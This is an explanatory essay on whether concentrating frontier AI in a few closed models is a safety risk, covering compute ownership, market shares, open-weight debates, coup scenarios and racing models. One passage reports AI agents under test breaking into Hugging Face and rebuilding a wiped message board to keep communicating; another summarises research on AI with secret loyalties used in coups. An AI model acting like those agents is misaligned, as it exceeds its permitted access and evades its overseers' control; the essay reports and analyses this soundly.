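# Frontier AI in a few closed models: whether concentration is a safety risk, and who has the compute for alternatives

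## How few companies build and host the most capable AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In December 2026 the leading ones come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which run them in data centres and sell access over the internet. Many businesses, governments and researchers depend on that access. AI safety specialists disagree about whether this arrangement is itself dangerous. Some worry about depending on a few suppliers whose systems outsiders cannot inspect. Others think models are easier to monitor and regulate when a few companies guard them than when anyone can download them.

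Both camps quote market figures, but these often measure different things, such as who owns the hardware, who builds the models or whose models customers pay for. Oracle, for example, owns one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips but mainly rents them out, while Anthropic sells one of the leading models and owns hardly any chips. Separating these measures helps in judging whether concentration is risky.

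### Weights and who holds them

An AI model of this kind consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's output fits the training data. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model, study its internal workings and alter its behaviour by training it further. Engineers call running a finished model "inference".

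The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers can use the model only as a hosted service, through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. The provider can log or refuse requests, raise the price or replace the model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models, Claude and GPT, work this way.

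The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. A hospital or a bank can then run the model on machines it controls, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Many customers still pay a hosting company to run open-weight models because the large ones need expensive hardware, but these customers can choose among hosts.

To learn how a developer made a model, an outsider needs the training data and training code as well as the weights. A model released with all three is fully open. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, counts Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight. His fully open examples, Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin, are less famous. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia releases much but not all of their training data.

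Fully open releases are rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and none includes the account of its training data that the definition requires. A Swiss public consortium, however, released everything for a national model it trained on public supercomputers.

"Open" and "closed" describe individual models, since one company can release both kinds. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models, and Google has published those of Gemma. Databricks, a data-platform company that tracks which models its business customers use, counts both families as open-weight.

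### Who owns the chips

Training and inference both run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five companies known as the hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

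Companies seldom publish how many chips they hold, so Epoch AI estimates the total in *AI Chip Owners*. It first infers sales from chip makers' reported revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then divides the chips among buyers, using what the makers disclose about their customers and what analysts and the press report about large purchases. For custom chips, Epoch AI (2026) credits Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group.

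Because chips differ in power, the researchers then convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre GPU. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Finally, the researchers run a computer model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and publish the median result.

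The method has limitations. Theoretical peak speed is only a loose guide to useful work, and a chip may sit unused for weeks or months after it is sold. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. An Epoch AI newsletter on the same dataset put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. That is close enough to support the general picture of a large and slowly rising majority, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

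Ownership is also uneven within the five. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, and TPUs account for almost four million of that. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total. That figure omits smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Smuggling may be significant, though Epoch thinks it unlikely to amount to the millions of chips needed to close the gap.

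### Who uses them

When Anthropic trains a model on Google's chips, those chips still count as Google's in the ownership figures. Epoch AI built a separate dataset to estimate how much compute model developers have available. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
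|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | the Colossus data centres, now owned by SpaceX |

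The ranges are wide because the evidence is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains where each number comes from. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converts that to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. This is a rival's guess, but it is consistent with the size of an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic. The figures for DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on what share of its chips each parent company assigns to frontier AI, which Epoch admits involves guesswork. It estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 46%, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

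The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold some 20 million by then, but not all were running. Epoch AI's earlier essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the world's working AI compute if installation takes three months, and about half if it takes six. The essay's conclusion that they probably used less than half looks sound but not certain.

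The rest of the world's AI compute was also in use. Some of it runs the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's and Google's users. According to Epoch, other likely uses are smaller developers' language models, hosting for open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Supply was tight in the first months of 2026, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%.

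The leading developers may also take a larger share soon. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In a deliberately naive projection, Epoch calculates that if the top two developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at that faster rate, they will hold 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Few forecasters would expect this trend to hold, since it needs enormous investment, but spending plans and contracts from 2026 also suggest a growing share. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about triple its 2025 budget. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the whole of one Colossus data centre and part of another. Even Google, the largest owner of compute, arranged to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October.

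### Who builds the leading models

The best closed models available to the public in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 and Astra ahead of the newly released Gemini 4 Neon. SpaceXAI's Grok and Meta's models compete with them, and both companies have compute on a similar scale.

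The leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the strongest American one is Amazon's Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days and Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Businesses also use other open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek.

More developers have models near the top than at the top. Mozilla reports that closed models held the first four places in Artificial Analysis's ranking of 1 September 2026, and open models held the next four.

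### Whose models customers use

Three providers reportedly account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs. Hrant Kostanyan repeated this figure in *Open-weight AI*, a September 2026 World Economic Forum article that recommends open-weight models as a remedy. He is AI governance lead at Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

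The number comes from *2025*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' yearly report on generative AI in business (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). The report estimates that Anthropic receives 40% of American companies' spending on AI model APIs for products in regular use, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025 and asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. It weighted the answers by the size of each company's application and checked the result against published finances. The estimate excludes consumers, chat subscriptions and companies outside the United States.

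Menlo discloses in its report that it is an investor in Anthropic. That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but less so about the combined total, which would stay the same if some of Anthropic's share belonged to OpenAI. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of 100 large companies by another venture capital firm, has the same three companies at the top but puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending and Anthropic and Google gaining on it. Epoch AI accepts Menlo's ranking of the three but treats the exact shares with caution.

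More recent evidence comes from Ramp, a business payments company that can see which AI firms its customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. A business that pays two providers counts for both, so these figures are not market shares. Spending is also concentrated among buyers, with 1% of businesses bringing in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group.

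The market share of open-weight models depends heavily on what is measured. Tully and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of enterprise use had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year, with Chinese models at only 1% of the total. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses payments to model-serving platforms, which host hundreds of models, as a rough proxy for open-model use. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI paid such a platform, up from 4.5% in January, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of these businesses seem to be using open models alongside closed ones.

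Open-weight models lead, by contrast, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models from one request to the next. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that they handled 69.1% of the tokens there (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in a week around the start of June. By July, Chinese open-weight models filled the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Open models are also heavily used elsewhere. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

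These numbers can all be right. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, and Tunguz notes that open models remain a fraction of all inference. Token share also differs from revenue share. If open models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, 69.1% of the tokens would bring in only about 18% of the revenue. Spending is therefore the better measure of who earns the money to build the next frontier model, though token counts better measure whose models are used most.

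### What concentration means

Few firms build the leading AI models, those firms keep the weights of their best models closed, and the compute needed to make or run a rival is scarce. Each of these can change without the others. SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in one month, which may add a serious competitor but does not make any weights public. One of the largest owners of chips made a new set of weights public with Ergo, but it still owns the chips. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek publish leading open-weight models, although Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute. A glut of cheap chips would make it easier to train a competitor to Claude, but would give Anthropic no reason to publish Claude's weights.

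## The case that concentration is itself a safety risk

In July 2026 much of the American AI industry publicly endorsed the view that relying on a few closed models is unsafe. On 24 July a group of companies published a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. In *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, Shepard (2026) names Nvidia and Microsoft as the group's leaders. The statement has no named author, but in *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) credits Microsoft with shepherding it.

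A week earlier, Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The companies' statement did not mention China, but Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent such restrictions.

The statement had 25 signatories on the first day, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* that OpenAI had signed by 25 July. Google also joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories. Anthropic never signed, and its chief executive,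 Dario Amodei, disputed the companies' claims about safety.

Many of the signatories would earn more if open-weight models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, Together AI and Fireworks AI host them for customers, and Reflection develops them. Replit builds its product on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI and Google have less obvious motives, since they mostly sell closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, which may still be true.

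Much of the statement is about price and competition. The companies argue that open weights let startups and universities avoid paying frontier prices for every task, and that they create competition among model developers, cloud providers and chip makers. These may be good reasons to support open models, but they are not safety arguments. If Claude, GPT and Gemini cost a tenth as much, the complaints about price would disappear, but an outage could still stop a hospital's work and outside researchers still could not examine the weights.

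### Losing a service

Microsoft and its co-signatories write that customers want to avoid depending on a single provider and losing the capabilities they have built up. This becomes a safety argument when the customer does critical work. Suppose a hospital adapts its software, data and staff training to one hosted model. The provider, or a government with power over it, can then withdraw the model, change it or restrict its use. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. If the hospital loses its model and cannot switch quickly to another, patients may suffer.

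The danger depends heavily on how hard the service is to replace. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, reviews the effects of concentration on human rights in the European Union and finds the risk greatest when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is difficult to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Marciniak does not treat concentration as a rights violation in itself. A customer who can move from Claude to GPT in an afternoon is in little danger from either company. But a choice of models can give a false impression of independence, because they may all run in the same cloud or on the same supplier's chips.

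A provider can also refuse a particular task while the service keeps running. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. This is a single incident, and the fallback worked, but it shows that a defender can lose access to closed models during an emergency even when the provider has no dispute with that customer.

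### Sharing a failure

The companies also warn that concentrating AI in a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". When many organisations use one model, a fault in the model, a bad update or a break-in at the provider can affect all of them at once.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 100 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each has a 1% chance of a serious AI fault on any given day. On average, one hospital a day has a fault, whether or not they share a model. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals have one on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same model and every fault affects all of them, they all have a fault together on one day in a hundred. Concentration therefore makes a large simultaneous failure far more likely, and leaves no unaffected hospital nearby to help.

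Real cases fall between these extremes. Models from different companies may share some faults, since developers train them on much of the same text. Open weights also help less here than the companies imply. If all 100 hospitals downloaded the same version of Kimi, they would still share its faults, though they would be safe from an outage at Moonshot and each could decide when to install an update. Using a variety of models, open or closed, protects against shared faults.

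### Faults that outsiders cannot detect

The companies write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". A provider tests its model before release, but its staff will miss some faults. Outside researchers might find them, but the provider decides how much access outsiders get, and it has a commercial reason to keep embarrassing faults quiet. Some faults therefore remain until they cause harm. With open weights, many more people can examine a model, find its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. The companies compare this with open-source software, where public scrutiny can make a program more secure.

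Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, makes a similar argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Databricks signed the joint statement, so he has an interest too. He writes, "Safety is error correction," and argues that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes.

He also describes a policy Anthropic adopted that allowed it to give worse answers, without notice, to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The case shows that a provider can secretly make a hosted model worse for selected users, although it does not involve a dangerous fault. Someone who runs a downloaded copy does not face that risk.

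The comparison with open-source software has limits. A programmer can read source code and work out what it does, but nobody can read a list of weights that way. Fixing a fault is also harder. The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are difficult to trace. Examining a very large model also takes compute, and Marciniak notes that researchers who lack it may be unable to test claims about frontier systems. Open weights therefore make some checks possible but do not guarantee that anyone will carry them out.

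### A small group that escapes its checks

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most serious version of the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought on how AI could help someone seize power.

Seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and engineers have to maintain its equipment. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, for instance, collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a leader could replace the people who might refuse with machines that obey.

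Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders could openly replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- People running an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later take part in a coup on their makers' behalf.
- A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use its skill in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until they could stage a coup.

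Concentration makes each of these easier. If one company supplies the AI for many government departments, a few of its staff could compromise all of them. If one project is far ahead, nobody else has AI good enough to uncover or resist its plans.

The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, and on institutions that deploy it without adequate safeguards. No one has carried out such a coup. The report's remedies also differ from the joint statement's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable systems with several independent parties, and buying AI for critical uses from more than one provider. A government could do all of this without anyone publishing model weights.

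Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 that letting a few companies control powerful closed models, in close cooperation with the government, is more dangerous than distributing open models widely. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* points out that Meta itself is now betting on closed models.

### Rules whose costs fall on others

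Concentration can also cause harm when nothing malfunctions and nobody intends harm, because the company that makes the rules does not have to live with the results. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) calls this "authority without consequence". A provider may know better than anyone what its model can do, but it does not know each customer's contracts, legal duties or approval procedures, and the customer bears most of the consequences when something goes wrong.

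One of Wang's examples is an AI agent that changes a setting on a company's live computer system. The AI provider sees a routine command, and only the company knows that the change could interrupt payments or which manager has to approve it. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology executives were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

Wang concludes that the organisation using the AI should have the final say over specific actions. Wang would still let providers control the release of dangerous capabilities, because they may see signs of cyber or biological misuse that no customer could. This is a large concession, since catastrophic misuse is the main reason for wanting a few guarded providers. Wang, who works at a company called Ond Holdings, rates customer control and provider control on six criteria. Customer control scores higher on five, but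 the ratings are Wang's own judgements. The argument is most convincing for everyday business decisions.

### Which premises are empirical

Each argument rests on facts that researchers can investigate, at least in principle. The arguments also call for different remedies, because having more closed providers would reduce some of the risks even if no one released open weights.

| Argument | Facts it depends on | Would more closed providers help? | Would open weights help? |
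|---|---|---|---|
| Users can lose a service | How often providers withdraw or change models, and how long switching takes | Yes, if customers can switch quickly | Yes, for users with suitable hardware or a choice of hosts |
| Users share failures | How many users rely on one model, and how often different models fail together | Yes, if the models have different faults | Only if users choose different models |
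| Outsiders cannot detect faults | Which faults researchers can find only with the weights | Little | Yes, if researchers have the skills and compute |
| A small group escapes its checks | Whether AI can replace soldiers and officials, and how far ahead one group can get | Yes, if the rivals are about equally capable | Partly, but would-be plotters gain capabilities too |
| Rule-makers do not bear the costs | Which losses providers have to pay for | Partly, because unhappy customers can leave | Yes, because users can set more of their own rules |

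Other premises are about values. Konwinski objected to Anthropic's policy mainly because the company had assumed the decision was its to make. "Good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. Someone who agrees will object to concentrated power even if the companies use it well, and no measurement can settle that disagreement.

### How experts rank the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

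The researchers divided AI risks into 24 types, and the experts rated the severity of only the types they knew about. For each type, they estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

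Power centralisation ranked fourth, with a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind the top three risks, which all scored 3.49. On average, the experts estimated an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Power centralisation was among the three greatest concerns for 23.5% of the experts. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

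These results show that many specialists take the risk seriously, but the 18% covers more than AI-enabled coups. The study's definition includes any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, and a huge financial loss could count as the catastrophe. The sample may also lean towards pessimism, because people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues add that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters.

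The study offers some support for Wang's complaint about who bears the harms. The experts agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation, but generally held governments and the developers of general-purpose models most responsible for addressing AI risks. But they also rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable to most risks, because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

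One of the three risks that scored 3.49 was competition between AI developers, which can push them to release unsafe systems. This complicates the case against concentration, because having more companies at the frontier would leave each with less power but could also give all of them more reason to rush.

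## The case that a few closed providers are safer

People who favour a few closed providers make three arguments. If rival developers push each other to release unsafe systems, fewer rivals may make AI safer. A company can control a model after release only if it keeps the weights. A small number of developers is also easier to test, guard and regulate.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Suppose someone discovers a way to make a hosted model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The provider can block such requests for every customer, search its logs for earlier cases, close accounts or take the model offline. If the model is open-weight, its developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants the virus will keep the old version, and nobody else will see their requests.

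Dario Amodei made this argument in *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after Microsoft, Nvidia and others issued their joint statement. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics had accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the other companies that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

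He disagreed with their claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against that weapon would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

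This is a hypothesis, and Amodei himself wants tests before release to settle the question. The answer may also differ between fields. Software companies can often fix a security flaw within days, and open models helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack. The argument for keeping weights private is strongest in fields where an attack takes much less time than the defence against it.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. A model that China trained in secret for its army could be extremely dangerous without anyone publishing its weights. He therefore sees little use in banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. A ban would not stop criminals or terrorists either, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead he proposes three measures:

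- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should stop industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This takes far less compute than training from scratch, and Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

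The first two measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so they suit its business as well as its stated concerns. The third would apply to Anthropic too. Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons because it faces that risk too.

### Fewer developers to test and guard

Thorough testing takes skilled people with deep access to a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Evaluators could plausibly do this at five companies, but not for every group that modifies a downloaded model. Anthropic has since begun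 working with such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match the commitment, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

Closed weights also have to stay secret. A thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards and use it unobserved, just like someone who downloads an open model. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who both worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, conclude that it is unclear whether combining projects would make theft more or less likely overall. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Fewer projects would have fewer security systems that could fail, and a larger project could spend more on protection. But it would also have more staff and buildings to protect, and its weights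 would attract more determined thieves.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that even a leading company finds it hard to guard its systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a United Nations scientific panel's findings on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May, but grasped its wider significance only during an audit in July. OpenAI then wiped a message board the agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

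OpenAI was able to pause some of its own work. In August, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks and was still holding back some of its largest training runs while it added safety controls. But OpenAI made that decision itself, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outside evaluators can warn a company but cannot make it stop. Supervision is more practical when there are few developers, but governments still have to give the supervisors power.

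### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of *n* teams draws a capability *c* at random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability decide most races, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

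Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

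- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because either AI would succeed with probability *s*, but the rival's success would be worth *e* less. The expected gain is therefore ε × *s* × *e*/µ.
- If the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain exceeds the cost. They stop when the two are equal, which happens at

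*s* = µ/(*e* × *n*).

That point is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

When µ = 1 and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With the same values, each of five teams would choose 1/5, raising the risk to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk falls to zero, but five teams still face a 60% risk.

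Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

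The race is more dangerous when teams know how strong they or their rivals are, because they can then judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

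These percentages come from a model in which precautions always slow a team down, only the first AI matters, and no government or customer rewards safety, so they are not forecasts. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of teams interacts with their enmity. When nobody knows anyone's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. An agreement that makes rivals less hostile could therefore reduce the danger as much as a merger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest both.

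More recent research supports the general concern about racing but complicates the result on information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. It also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Not knowing a rival's capabilities may make a firm less tempted to gamble in a single race, but it may also make the rival harder to trust over time.

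Having only two competitors may not be enough to prevent unsafe development either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

Competition can improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that people have joined Anthropic because of particular safety practices, and that other companies then became more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too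 low.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 gave the leading companies a reason to slow down together. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that did so alone could lose its position.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatures a day after publication. An early count included 546 people from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both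 signed, and their companies endorsed the letter.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Altman agreed, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. This kind of understanding is easier to reach when there are only a few providers.

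But a few competitors that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. That same month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged slowdown as a potential harm to paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Even if the allegations fail in court, the threat of a lawsuit could discourage an agreement.

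A government could avoid this problem by requiring every company to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks the American government could already do so with little preparation.

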